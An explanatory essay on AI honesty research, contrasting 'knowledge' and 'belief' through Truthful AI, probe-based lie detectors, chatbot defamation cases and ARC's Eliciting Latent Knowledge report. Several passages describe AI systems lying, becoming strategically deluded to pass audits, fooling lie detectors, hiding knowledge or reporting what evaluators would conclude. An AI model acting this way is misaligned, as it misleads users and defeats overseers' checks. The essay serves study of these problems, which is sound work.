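# Why AI Honesty Research Speaks of What Models Know Rather Than What They Believe

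## Knowledge, belief and honesty: the terms and who uses which

Research on honest AI studies how to build AI systems that do not mislead people and how to tell when a system is misleading them. Most of it concerns language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Later work still cites definitions from two late-2021 papers. *Truthful AI* is by Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, most of them at Oxford, and *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* is by Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic.

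In ordinary usage, honesty concerns what the speaker believes. A witness who sincerely points to the wrong man has made a mistake, not lied. Much AI honesty research, however, is about what models know. Its best-known problem, eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), is how to train an AI to report what it knows when humans cannot check the answer. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) summarises the worry that a model may have internal features that track the truth while its outputs follow whatever an evaluator can currently observe.

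The word "knowledge" recurs across recent titles. *Split Personality Training* (2026) has "Revealing Latent Knowledge" in its subtitle. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) begins with the honesty of AI systems as a central challenge for safety, and within a few paragraphs describes the problem as finding knowledge that a model has but does not put into words by default. Even *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) offers to read "knowledge a model won't reveal", although a lie is usually understood as a statement that the speaker does not believe.

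"Know" is an odd choice of word because knowledge, on nearly every account, has to be true, and belief does not. A model can honestly report a falsehood it picked up in training, even though a falsehood cannot be known.

### What the words mean

Knowledge here means knowing that something is so, such as knowing that Canberra is the capital of Australia. Knowing a person or knowing how to ride a bicycle may be different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* sets out the traditional analysis, which has three conditions for someone to know that p: p is true, they believe that p, and they have adequate justification for believing it.

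Truth is the least disputed of the three. Nobody knows that Hillary Clinton won the 2016 US presidential election, because she lost it. Philosophers call a verb or a state *factive* when it requires truth in this way. But English speakers also say that plenty of people "knew" Clinton would win, and the philosopher Allan Hazlett has argued from such sentences that the verb "knows" is not factive. Most philosophers who study knowledge treat these sentences as exaggeration. Hazlett's claim is only about the verb, and according to the encyclopedia's *Notes to The Analysis of Knowledge*, he accepts that the state of knowing requires truth. Still, an AI researcher who used "knows" loosely would be following a common English usage.

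The belief condition has a few more critics. In 1966, Colin Radford described a quiz contestant, Albert, who thinks he is guessing when he says Queen Elizabeth died in 1603. He is right, and he answers so many other questions correctly that he has evidently learned the material and never forgotten it. Radford concluded that Albert knows the date without believing it. Many philosophers reply that Albert does believe it tacitly, or that he does not really know it. But there is some evidence that ordinary speakers side with Radford, so readers may find "it knows the answer, though it doesn't believe it" less contradictory than the traditional analysis implies.

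The third condition is meant to rule out luck. A man who is sure, for no reason, that a coin will land tails does not know that it will, even if it does. Epistemologists have argued over what must be added to true belief since Edmund Gettier published his counterexamples in 1963, but the dispute matters little for AI honesty, where the problems start with the first condition. Some philosophers recognise a weaker sense of "know" that drops the third condition but still requires truth. A teacher who asks how many students know that Vienna is the capital of Austria may only want the number who answer "Vienna", however they came by the answer. Exams and many tests of language models work the same way.

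In the standard philosophical sense, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), belief is the attitude of taking something to be true. It implies neither doubt nor reflection. People believe, for example, that they have heads. In everyday English, however, "I believe the shop is open" often signals uncertainty, and "I believe" can also announce something like religious conviction. The entry on belief in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science suggests that these overtones have made researchers on the human mind wary of the term too. Social psychologists have preferred "attitudes" and cognitive psychologists "expectations". AI researchers who avoid "belief" are therefore following an old habit, though they may also have other reasons.

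Belief in this sense is all or nothing. A *credence* is a degree of belief, which philosophers express as a number between 0 and 1. Someone who is 80% confident that it will rain (the figure used in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*) has a credence of 0.8 in rain. How belief and credence fit together is an open question, and the encyclopedia's *Formal Representations of Belief* describes several mutually incompatible answers. Like beliefs, credences do not have to match the facts. A forecaster who gives rain a credence of 0.8 may have reported her state of mind perfectly even if the day stays dry.

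On the traditional analysis, a person believes everything they know. The difference between the two words matters for honesty mainly when a belief is false, because a rule to say what you believe covers false beliefs and a rule to say what you know does not.

### Honest and truthful

Evans and colleagues drew the distinction that most later papers borrow. An AI system is *honest* if it states only what it believes, and *truthful* if it states only what is true. They write both as conditionals that hold for every statement S:

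- Honest: if the system states S, it believes S.
- Truthful: if the system states S, S is true.

They add a third property, *undeluded*, for a system whose beliefs are all true. A system that is both honest and undeluded must also be truthful, because it believes everything it states, and everything it believes is true. In practice they relax the standard for truthfulness and count a system as truthful if it rarely states falsehoods, because no speaker who says much can avoid every error. They keep the standard for honesty strict because a fully honest system may be possible.

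Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia. The right answer is Canberra, and a common wrong answer is Sydney. The city the model names can vary independently of the city it takes to be the capital.

| | The model answers "Canberra" | The model answers "Sydney" |
|---|---|---|
| **It takes Canberra to be the capital** | Honest and truthful | Neither honest nor truthful |
| **It takes Sydney to be the capital** | Truthful but not honest | Honest but not truthful |

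The case in the bottom left cell can easily occur, even though it seems perverse. A model that had learned the wrong capital could name the right one while trying to deceive the user, leaving the user better informed.

Knowledge, strictly understood, can occur only in the top row. A test for concealed knowledge in this strict sense would therefore catch the dishonest model in the top row but miss the one in the bottom row, which has no knowledge of the capital to conceal. A test for a mismatch between statement and belief would catch both. The vocabulary of knowledge covers only some of the cases that matter to researchers who care about honesty as Evans and colleagues defined it.

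How much that matters depends on how often models are in the bottom row. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) refers to knowledge in its title, but its theorems are about honesty. It includes a proof that honesty and truthfulness coincide in any agent that is capable enough and well enough informed. For such an agent the bottom row is empty, and the choice between the two words makes no difference to which answers count as honest. Real models are not guaranteed to meet those conditions. Evans and colleagues mention that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would repeat the superstition that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. The sentence would be the same whether the model believed the superstition or was imitating people who do, just as "Sydney" is the same word in both cells of the right-hand column. Partly for this reason, Evans and colleagues recommend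 truthfulness as the standard, since a judge can check the statement without first settling what the machine believes.

### Looking inside a model

To tell the cells apart, researchers have to look at more than the answer, which they can do with a language model. A language model is a program that takes in text and computes which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next. It writes by repeating that step. It learns to do this by training on very large amounts of text, and developers usually then train it further on human judgements of its answers. To get from the text to the prediction, the model computes long lists of numbers, called its *activations*, layer after layer. A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to read information off the activations, such as whether the statement the model is processing is true. The simplest probe is a weighted sum of the numbers with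 a cut-off.

A probe might point to Canberra while the model writes "Sydney". Researchers have results like this in mind when they say that a model knows something it does not say. *Split Personality Training* cites a 2024 study of "quirky" language models by Alex Mallen and Nora Belrose, in which probes recovered correct answers from the activations even when the models' outputs were wrong.

Dingeto's lie detector belongs to the same family of methods. It adapts the Concealed Information Test, in which an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible decoys and watches for a stronger reaction to the one the suspect remembers. Dingeto gives a model a question with candidate answers and reads from its internal states which one it recognises as correct. The method identified that answer with a balanced accuracy of 0.70 to 0.87 across eight models, compared with 0.28 to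 0.40 on questions the models did not know and 0.25 expected by chance. The score stayed high when a model hid an answer it had, but fell to the level of an unknown question when researchers had removed the information through unlearning. This is decent evidence that the method can distinguish hiding from ignorance, which the answers alone cannot do. "Recognise", like "know", is normally factive, so the description has no obvious place for a belief that happened to be wrong.

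*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) challenges the idea that the information is hidden. It notes how common claims of the form "models know more than they show" have become, and asks how much of the gap requires access to a model's internals. In its experiments, the information survived from the internal states to the last step before the answer and was lost only there. The paper concludes that "The knowledge is not hidden." No one in this dispute over whether the knowledge is hidden objects to calling it knowledge.

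### What published definitions of honesty say

All this suggests a field that has swapped belief for knowledge. The definitions of honesty that researchers have published give a more confusing picture.

Askell and colleagues proposed that an AI assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless, a formula that spread widely. They say an honest AI should give accurate information and be calibrated, meaning that when it claims 80% confidence it should be right 80% of the time. They call it crucial that the AI also be honest about its own capabilities and "levels of knowledge", and imitating the answers of a humble and honest-seeming expert does not count. Ideally, the AI would also be honest about its internal state, as far as it can access that state.

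The first of these demands is what the table calls truthfulness. "Knowledge" enters through the demand that the system not overstate how much it knows. The system's own beliefs are not mentioned. In an appendix, Askell and colleagues define honesty a second time, as always trying to convey accurate information and to avoid deceiving people. A footnote there uses the word "beliefs" for the listener's beliefs, which the assistant should not make false. Askell and colleagues acknowledge in the footnote that stating only truths can conflict with causing no false beliefs, as when someone misleads with a true remark.

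In *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) collected the definitions then in use and complained that their variety was confusing the research. The list includes the belief-based definition from *Truthful AI* and a much more demanding one, on which a model is honest if it can express in language everything that its internal states represent. They adopted the two criteria they considered most widely accepted. *Self-knowledge* means that a model recognises what it knows and what it does not, so that it can say "I don't know" or signal uncertainty. *Self-expression* means that it faithfully expresses its knowledge.

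Both criteria depend on the word "know", and neither mentions belief. Li and colleagues note that in philosophy, self-knowledge is a person's understanding of their own mental states, including beliefs and desires. Applied to language models, the term covers only the distinction between what a model knows and what it doesn't. The second criterion, self-expression, uses "knowledge" more broadly, to include both what a model learned in training and "in-context knowledge", such as an article that the user pastes into the conversation. The definition doesn't exclude articles that are wrong.

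Self-expression also requires more than Evans and colleagues' definition of honesty does. By their definition, a model that stays silent is honest, because it has asserted nothing it doesn't believe. Li and colleagues count a model's failure to express what it knows as dishonest. This may be part of why researchers favour "knowledge", since people often say that someone knows something and won't tell, but rarely that someone believes something and won't tell.

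Some researchers use "knowledge" and "belief" for the same thing. In *Alignment for Honesty*, Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023) took their definition of honesty from Confucius. An honest model answers the questions it knows and admits to those it does not. Their glossary separates *world knowledge*, the facts that people generally accept, from *model knowledge*, whatever a particular model has learned. If a model's training data named Abraham Lincoln as the first US president, that claim would be part of its model knowledge. They say that a model repeating the claim is candidly expressing its "learned belief". Model knowledge therefore need not be true, and is what a philosopher would call belief. Elsewhere, they say outright that honesty is about a model stating what it believes.

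In their experiments they nevertheless approximate knowledge by correct answers, which rests on two assumptions. First, they assume that a wrong answer to a general-knowledge question is more likely to be made up than to be a falsehood the model has learned. Second, they set lying aside, because models of that time seldom gave wrong answers to questions they "knew" unless prompted or trained to. In terms of the table, they treat the bottom row (learned falsehoods) as nearly empty and the top right cell (lying) as rare. That was a defensible simplification for trivia questions in 2023, but it is much less useful to anyone worried about lying.

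The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities that grew out of an April 2025 conference of more than 100 participants from 11 countries, returns to the language of belief. Where interpretability methods, which study a model's internal workings, can determine what a system "assesses to be true or false", the document defines dishonesty as stating something "'believed' to be false". The inner quotation marks are in the original and suggest reservations about the word. Stating a falsehood that the system assesses to be true is incompetence. Where researchers have no insight into what, if anything, a model assesses to be true, honesty is "operationally undefined", that is, no measurement would give it a meaning.

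That definition does not use "know", and "assesses to be true" is close to a dictionary definition of "believes". But researchers put quotation marks around "know" as well as "believe". Li and colleagues write that models might "know" an answer internally and fail to "say" it, with quotation marks around both verbs, and Yang and colleagues do the same with "know". Changing the verb has not removed whatever embarrassment there is about describing a program in mental terms.

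The premise that honesty research speaks of knowledge rather than belief is therefore about half right. Some definitions of honesty use one term, some use the other, and some papers use both. The preference for "knowledge" is much clearer in work that tries to get information out of a model (ELK, the probes and the experiments with secrets), even when the work is presented as a contribution to honesty. Researchers in this area might prefer the word because they mean it strictly, so that whatever a model knows must be true. They might be using it as a short name for whatever their probes and tests measure. Or they might be trying to avoid saying that a machine believes or intends anything, though this could hardly succeed on the traditional analysis, which holds that whoever knows something also believes it.

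## The Truthful AI proposal: judging statements without asking about belief

Evans and colleagues wrote *Truthful AI* as a governance proposal, and they wanted a rule that outsiders could enforce. They worried that a single system could tell personalised falsehoods to millions of people. A system that selects statements for their effect, such as closing a sale, won't necessarily select true ones. Existing laws and customs against lying often depend on whether the speaker meant to deceive, and it is unclear how to apply that test to a program.

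"Truthful AI" therefore defines a lie without mentioning intent. An AI system lies when it makes a false statement that some process selected for the speaker's benefit, with little or no weight given to truth. Suppose a company trains a system to write headlines by rewarding it for clicks. If false headlines attract more clicks, the training will favour them, perhaps without anyone at the company noticing. Those headlines are lies on this definition, even if the system did not intend to deceive anyone and had no opinion about whether they were true.

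The ordinary notion of a lie depends instead on what the speaker believes and is trying to do, and many people would say that a liar who accidentally tells the truth has still lied. The model that takes Sydney to be the capital of Australia and says "Canberra" to mislead a user would be lying in the ordinary sense, but not in Evans and colleagues' sense, because Canberra is the capital.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), the report in which the Alignment Research Center (ARC) set out the ELK problem, reintroduces intent by describing Truthful AI as a family of norms against AI systems "deliberately misrepresenting reality". This description is one line in a list of related work, so it may not matter much. But the proposal is meant to prevent things like a false headline that nobody chose deliberately, and a judge who had to prove intent would again have to examine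 the system's mind.

### Why not require honesty?

An honesty standard would let an AI system state only what it believes. Evans and colleagues object that third parties may need to verify whether a system complies, and belief is hard to verify. An outsider can find out whether a mattress relieves back pain without examining the internals of the AI sales assistant that recommended it. To check whether the assistant believed its own claim, the outsider would have to examine those internals and would also need an account of what it means for an AI system to believe something, and there is no agreed account. Evans and colleagues reject a standard against damaging falsehoods for a similar reason. A judge would have to trace the effects of a statement well beyond the conversation, and would miss people who never realised they had been deceived.

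Evans and colleagues do not deny that AI systems have beliefs. They define honesty in terms of belief, suggest that something like a lie detector might one day measure it, and think that later standards could assess honesty too. They also expect a fully truthful system to be honest almost always, presumably because it would be hard to say only true things on every subject while believing something else.

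The other argument in *Truthful AI* is about incentives, and it would hold even with a perfect lie detector. If a system has a strong incentive to say false things but is penalized for saying things it does not believe, it has an incentive to believe false things. *Truthful AI* calls a system that has responded to this incentive *strategically deluded*.

Take an assistant that sells mattresses. One model does nothing for back pain, but 30% of customers buy it if the assistant says that it helps, and only 10% if the assistant says that it does not. (All these figures are invented.) The developer trains the assistant to earn as many points as possible. A sale earns one point, and an auditor who never makes a mistake deducts one point for each breach of the standard in force. The average score per customer is then:

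| The assistant's belief and statement | No standard | Honesty standard | Truthfulness standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believes it does not help, says it does not | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Believes it does not help, says it does | 0.3 | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| Believes it helps, says it does | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.7 |
| Believes it helps, says it does not | 0.1 | −0.9 | 0.1 |

Under the honesty standard, the assistant that sincerely believes the mattress helps scores best. Training can produce this belief without anyone planning it, because it adjusts the numbers inside a model towards whatever scores well, and those numbers hold the model's beliefs, if it has any, as well as its sales pitch. A developer could also produce the belief on purpose by training the assistant on the manufacturer's brochures and withholding the medical evidence. In both cases, customers hear the same falsehood and the auditor finds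 no dishonesty to report.

In the last column, the score depends only on what the assistant says, so the assistant gains nothing from holding a convenient belief. This works even if the auditor is imperfect. If the auditor catches a fraction *q* of the false claims, a false claim scores 0.3 − *q* on average, and the truth scores 0.1. The truth therefore scores higher as long as the auditor catches more than one false claim in five.

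This argument rests on incentives rather than experiments, and real training might go differently. A model might learn to fool the lie detector instead of changing its beliefs. False beliefs can also lower a model's score, since an assistant that really thinks the mattress treats back pain may mishandle complaints and returns. The argument is most convincing for beliefs that bring in a lot of money and affect little else.

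Defining honesty by what an assistant knows, rather than what it believes, would not help much. The deluded assistant doesn't know that the mattress is useless, so it isn't concealing anything it knows. A rule to state only what one knows would prohibit its claim, but only because a false claim can't be known. An auditor who can establish that the claim is false doesn't need to check what the assistant knows.

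### Negligent falsehoods

A rule against every false statement would punish blameless errors, such as reporting a claim that all the available evidence supports but a later discovery overturns. Evans and colleagues therefore propose to forbid only *negligent falsehoods*, which are statements that AI systems of the time should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. The minimum standard could rise as systems improve, so a mistake that is excusable one year might be negligent a few years later.

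To recognise something is to come to know it, so Evans and colleagues have brought a question about knowledge back into the standard after arguing that judges should leave the system's beliefs alone. The standard resembles "should have known" in negligence law. A driver who pulls out sincerely believing that the road is clear is still negligent if a careful driver would have looked. The court compares the driver with a careful person in the same position, and can do so without settling what this driver believed.

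A judge could treat the mattress assistant in the same way. Evans and colleagues discuss checking statements against ground truth, meaning the answers that the evaluators treat as correct, and comparing a system with other systems. The judge might give the same product information to several comparable systems and ask each how likely it is that the mattress relieves back pain. If most of them answer 5%, the assistant was negligent to state flatly that the mattress relieves back pain. The judge can conclude this without asking what the assistant believes. The other systems don't need to have beliefs either, because their answers serve only to show that a better answer was feasible. A search engine that turned up the medical evidence would show the same thing.

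A judge can therefore apply the standard to most statements about the outside world without claiming anything about the beliefs of the system being judged. The judge does need to compare the assistant with systems that had similar information. If only the assistant, or only the other systems, had seen a test report, the comparison would be little help in deciding what the assistant should have recognised. The judge can use logs to establish what information the assistant had.

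Statements that a system makes about itself are harder to judge. "I believe this mattress would suit you" is true only if the assistant believes it, so here truthfulness requires honesty. Evans and colleagues treat such statements separately because judging them takes evidence about the system itself, which other systems can't provide. A developer could forbid the assistant to talk about itself, but this would rule out *truthfulness amplification*, one of the more promising safeguards. In truthfulness amplification, a user follows up a doubtful answer with further questions, such as whether the system has just tried to manipulate them, and this works only if the system's statements about itself are true.

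Comparison with other systems also fails for the most capable ones. Suppose one system is far better than any other at medicine and makes a false claim that no other system could have caught. By comparison with the others, the claim is an excusable error. But the system may have been able to recognise the falsehood, and may even have done so. To find out, the judge would have to investigate what this system could recognise, probably by looking inside it, and "should have known" would become a question about one system's mind after all. Humans also have the most trouble catching falsehoods from these frontier systems.

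A system that is sincerely wrong about something its peers would have got right still violates the standard, even though it has been honest. This could seem harsh between people, but Evans and colleagues think that AI systems can bear a stricter rule, because a machine's right to say false things may matter less than a person's and because high standards may be easier for machines to meet. They also point out that nobody can hold an AI system to account as they would an employee, which makes rules about indirect responsibility more important. In practice, the standard would work more like a product safety rule than a moral judgement on the speaker.

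### Negligence in court

Meanwhile, courts have begun to apply existing law to decide what companies owe to people defamed by their chatbots. The cases show how differently a negligence test can treat a false statement by an AI system.

*Walters v. OpenAI* began when a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a legal complaint involving the Second Amendment Foundation. Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* recounts that ChatGPT described the radio host Mark Walters as a defendant accused of embezzling from the foundation. ChatGPT had made up the accusation, and it added details when the journalist asked for more. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without a trial.

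Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* sets out several independent reasons the court gave. ChatGPT had repeatedly warned that it could be wrong, so a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the answer as fact. The journalist had not believed it, and confirmed within 90 minutes that it was false. Walters also failed to show either negligence or "actual malice", which in American defamation law means knowing that a statement is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is. Actual malice is closer to dishonesty than negligence is, and it is not obvious whose knowledge would count when no person wrote the sentence.

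*When ChatGPT Lies* (2026), a review by the law firm Benesch, finds that plaintiffs in the first such cases are struggling because courts apply traditional defamation rules. According to Benesch, the court in *Walters* assessed negligence by considering whether a reasonable publisher would have acted differently. OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in trying to reduce errors of this kind.

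That evidence concerns the company's conduct, but Evans and colleagues judge negligence by the statement itself, so even a careful company can produce a negligent falsehood. Their test might well have led to the opposite result. It would have depended on whether AI systems of 2023, given the same information as ChatGPT, could have recognised that the accusation was probably false.

Negligence in English law also depends on people's fault. According to Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*, which summarises a statement by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a negligence claim requires a duty of care, a breach and resulting harm. An employer can be liable for an employee's wrongs, but an AI tool is not a person, so nobody is liable for its actions in that way. A professional who fails to validate a tool's output may well be negligent. *Truthful AI* would drop the requirement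 of harm and judge the output itself.

A warning that the system makes mistakes does not always protect the company. *Is AI Responsible for Misleading Us?* (Boyd, 2026) describes a German case in which Google's AI overview falsely called two publishers scams with a history of fraud. Google argued that its notice telling users to double-check responses freed it from liability. The court disagreed, and Google plans to appeal. The rulings in Georgia and Germany come from different legal systems, so they do not strictly conflict. The United States has no single federal standard, and Och (2026), in *Negligence & AI*, expects courts there to grow more fragmented and inconsistent.

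*AI and Liability* (2026), an opinion essay that first appeared in The Guardian, would go further than negligence. It argues that companies should be held responsible for what their AI systems say, even if this makes AI lawyers and doctors commercially unviable. On that view, a company could not defend itself by showing that every other company's system makes the same mistakes.

### Who decides what is true?

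A truthfulness standard needs someone to judge what is true, and readers immediately criticised the proposal on this point. In the online discussion of the paper, one commenter said that a 16th-century society using the same methods would have ended up with an AI that recommended leeches for a fever. The commenter argued that such a society would really be enforcing agreement with the majority. Another doubted that decentralised bodies would resist political capture, given the complaints of bias in Wikipedia and academia. Open-source software and prediction markets do better, but they deal with questions whose answers become clear fairly quickly.

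Evans and colleagues had already acknowledged that any mechanism for judging truth will make errors, and that political interests could seize one for censorship or propaganda. Their suggestions include having several competing evaluation bodies, letting people opt into standards, and setting stricter rules for nuclear safety than for philosophers' thought experiments. In the discussion, they added that political capture is a matter of degree. Many questions, such as whether a doctor has expertise in a particular sub-field, are not political, and only an extremely biased evaluator would get them wrong.

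When evaluators cannot settle a question, the paper suggests penalising only overconfidence. A flat statement that a high minimum wage does not reduce employment would count as negligent, but a hedged version that mentions the disagreement would pass. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum replied to Evans and colleagues that people often disagree about whether a claim is controversial. The suggestion shifts some of the argument from whether a claim is true to whether it is disputed, which may be easier to settle but is hardly neutral.

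A more damaging form of the objection is that a truthfulness standard protects against strategic delusion only where the evaluators are right. Suppose the evaluators have read the brochure and wrongly accept that the mattress relieves back pain. Under the same incentives, an assistant that repeats the claim now earns 0.3 points per customer, and one that correctly denies it earns −0.9. Training will favour an assistant that either lies to satisfy the evaluators or comes to share their mistake. One commenter predicted that this would happen on a large scale, with "Ministries of Truth" training AI systems to follow a party line. The systems would learn to deceive or come to believe the party line, and the public would trust them more because they were certified.

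The same worry came up in *AMA on Truthful AI*, an online question-and-answer session, along with the suggestion that people would otherwise learn to distrust AI. A co-author of the paper replied that repeated deception by AI would probably bring some kind of regulation anyway. The co-author added that people might not learn to distrust AI, since human charlatans have devoted followers and AI charlatans could experiment far more. The team was not yet recommending any specific regulation.

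Joe Collman's essay *Truthfulness standards and credibility* argues that the proposal's name is misleading because evaluators cannot measure truthfulness. They can measure only what Collman calls *credibility*, which means rarely saying anything the evaluators consider egregiously untrue. Evaluators therefore penalise *suspected* negligent falsehoods, and developers will optimise for avoiding suspicion. Collman expects the worst trouble with falsehoods that almost everyone wants to believe. A company whose AI denied one would face a public outcry, and if the AI must also be consistent, it will need further falsehoods to support the popular one.

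Collman also points out that a system can mislead people without a single negligent falsehood. If a customer wrongly thinks that doctors test every mattress labelled "orthopaedic", the assistant can mislead them just by truthfully mentioning that a mattress carries the label. Barring outright falsehoods could push systems towards such methods, which are harder to notice, while the certificate encourages people to trust them. This is a fair criticism of relying on the standard alone. But an honesty standard of the kind Evans and colleagues define would also allow the assistant's statement, because the assistant believes what it says about the label.

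Evaluators can also be wrong because the question is too hard for them. Evans and colleagues compare people judging the statements of very capable AI systems to a hunter-gatherer judging the claim that birds evolved from dinosaurs. In the central counterexample that Christiano and colleagues give, a model trained on human judgements learns to say what a human would conclude, even when the human is mistaken. They call such cases simple obstructions to truthful AI and describe ELK as an attempt to overcome them. If nobody can check a statement, a truthfulness standard loses its main practical advantage over an honesty standard, and researchers have to find out what the model itself has worked out.

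## What "knows" means in the Eliciting Latent Knowledge report

Christiano and colleagues present this problem through a thought experiment about the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond. The building has too many sensors and moving parts for people to operate well, so an AI system operates it. One part of the system, the *predictor*, takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system does this for many sequences. People judge whether the predicted videos look good, a model learns to imitate their judgements, and the SmartVault carries out a sequence that this model scores highly.

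Some sequences score well because they keep robbers out, and others because they swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera in ways that nobody watching the video could detect. More cameras would help, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on them because a capable enough system might find plans that fool those too. They think it would be dangerous to need ever more sensors to guard against the system meant to protect the diamond, so they would rather ask the predictor what is going on.

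### From prediction to knowledge

Christiano and colleagues think the predictor has knowledge to elicit because it predicts the video correctly. Once someone has tampered with the camera, it no longer shows what is happening in the room, so a predictor that treated it as a working camera would predict the wrong picture. They conclude that, intuitively, the predictor "knows" about the tampering. They put "knows" in quotation marks here, but omit them when they describe their research method and write that a model knows its answer is wrong.

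This inference is reasonable but could be wrong. A predictor might have learned only that a certain sequence of actions leads to an unchanging picture, as a child can learn that a switch turns off the light without knowing anything about wiring. This is more plausible if the trick is common in the training data than if the predictor has to work it out for itself.

Christiano and colleagues avoid doubt about what the predictor knows by stipulating how it reasons. In their main test case, it uses a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilities. If it predicts a picture of the diamond because a robber will tamper with the camera, the tampering must show up somewhere in the probabilities it assigns to those variables. They don't expect real models to reason this neatly, but they see no reason to trust a training method on messier models if it fails on this one.

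*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes a robber who first makes the camera show a safe diamond whatever happens, and steals the diamond only if nobody will notice. The report uses the example to criticize a training method, but the example also shows how little a predictor may need to work out. After the tampering, the picture will be the same whether or not the robber takes the diamond, so a predictor trained only to get the picture right could work out the tampering without working out whether the diamond is stolen. Its accurate predictions are therefore better evidence that it knows about the tampering than that it knows about the theft.

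Christiano and colleagues add that facts about the camera and the diamond are objective properties of the outside world, not claims about what the AI is "trying" to do or whether it is "lying". This remark is about the questions people would ask, which concern the diamond and not the AI's motives. It is not a refusal to attribute mental states to the AI. Shortly afterwards, the report says that evaluators would not need to understand anything *else* about the AI's mental state, which suggests that what the AI knows is part of that state. Christiano and colleagues also mention models' beliefs and describe the kind of reporter they hope for as honest.

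### Two reporters with the same score

Developers would give the predictor a second output, called a *reporter*, that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions in ordinary language. They would train the reporter on situations where people are sure what happened, for instance because the AI running the vault is weak and tampers with the camera only in obvious ways. They would hope that it also answers honestly when people can't tell what happened.

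Training could produce either of two reporters. The *direct translator* translates what the predictor has computed into human terms. If the predictor represents what is at every point in space, the direct translator finds the diamond in that representation and reports whether it is in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country. The *human simulator* uses only the videos and the action sequence to predict what a person who saw them would conclude. The table shows how each would answer "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

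| What happens | What the camera shows | Correct label in training | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | The diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A robber takes it in full view | An empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| A robber takes it and fakes the picture | The diamond | None | No | Yes |

Training adjusts a model to reduce its *loss*, a measure of how badly its answers match the labels. Both reporters match every label in the first two rows, so they have the same loss, and something else must determine which one training produces. The third row has no label because people can't tell what happened. If they labelled it anyway, they would write "Yes", and training would favour the human simulator because the simulator makes the same mistake.

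Much of the report proposes ways to break this tie, such as penalising reporters that are complicated or slow, and describes how each could fail. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) announced the work in *ARC's first technical report*, which describes the core difficulty as learning to map between the AI's model of the world and a human's. ARC then invited proposals from the public. It received 197 and awarded 32 prizes, according to *ELK prize results*. One idea was to reward reporters whose answers vary more, because the direct translator distinguishes the first row from the third and the human simulator doesn't. But a bad reporter could earn the same reward by varying its answers at random. Researchers still use the distinction between direct translators and human simulators, for instance in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*.

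### What a counterexample has to show

Christiano and colleagues describe their method as a game in which a "builder" proposes a way to train the reporter and a "breaker" looks for a case where it fails. To win, the breaker has to argue three things:

- The model understands the question. One way to establish this is to show that it can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question about what the words mean.
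- The model's answer is unambiguously wrong. "The diamond is safe" is clearly wrong if a robber has swapped it for a fake and run off. It is less clearly wrong if someone has replaced the diamond's atoms one by one over many years.
- The model knows that its answer is wrong. This is most likely when it correctly predicts the observable consequences of an event but says the event didn't happen.

A human simulator, which reports what people would think, can make the builder lose the game even if it has no aim of its own. The breaker therefore does not have to show that the model intended to deceive anyone.

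### Seven signs that a model knows

An appendix to the report, headed "What does 'knowledge' mean?", lists seven features that together strongly suggest that a model knew a better answer than the one it gave. Suppose a robber has swapped the diamond for a fake. The reporter says the diamond is still in the room, and the better answer is that it isn't. People can't see any difference on camera, but the fake glints slightly differently, and the predictor gets the glints right. (The glints are not in the report, but without them the last three criteria are harder to apply.)

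1. *The question is unambiguously about something in the real world*, both here and in the relevant training examples. This one is about where the diamond is.
2. *The two answers are very different.* "Yes" and "no" clearly are. If the question had been how much the diamond weighs, two answers within the margin of uncertainty would not be different enough.
3. *The fact has observable effects that people roughly understand.* People know that a diamond in the room normally appears on camera. They don't need to know what else could produce the same picture.
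4. *The AI understands how people use the relevant words, and would answer correctly where people can check, if this lowered its loss.* It can predict that nobody would call the diamond "in the room" while a robber is driving away with it, and it reports thefts that happen in full view.
5. *The fact matters to the model's training task.* The best prediction of the video depends on whether the object on the pedestal is the diamond or the fake.
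6. *Something in the model's computation reliably tracks the fact, and this lowers the model's loss.* Some pattern of activations changes when the diamond leaves, and the predictor uses it to get the glints right. A pattern that changed with the diamond but played no part in the prediction would not count.
7. *On this occasion, the model's output has a much lower loss than it would have had if its answer had been the better one*, because of the same pattern. The predicted video matches the glints of the fake, and would have been a worse match for the real diamond.

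The seventh criterion is difficult to apply to a perfect deception. Suppose the robber had instead made the camera replay a flawless picture of the diamond. The predicted video would be equally accurate whether or not the diamond was still there, so its accuracy would not be evidence that the model knew about the theft. It would still be evidence that the model knew about the tampering, because a working camera would have shown the robber. This is a difficulty for the agenda because ARC worries most about thefts that leave no visible trace. Asking whether the camera is working may be more useful than asking about the diamond.

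The criteria require truth, because the better answer has to be right in the real world. They also require something inside the model that tracks the fact and that the model uses. They don't mention belief, but this second requirement is close to what people mean when they say that a simple system "takes" the diamond to be gone.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" doesn't mention justification either. Reliable tracking partly replaces it by ruling out lucky guesses, and some philosophers think justification is just reliability. But the model doesn't have to be able to defend its answer, or even register that it has one. Radford's quiz contestant, who gets the date right while convinced that he is guessing, might well pass a similar test.

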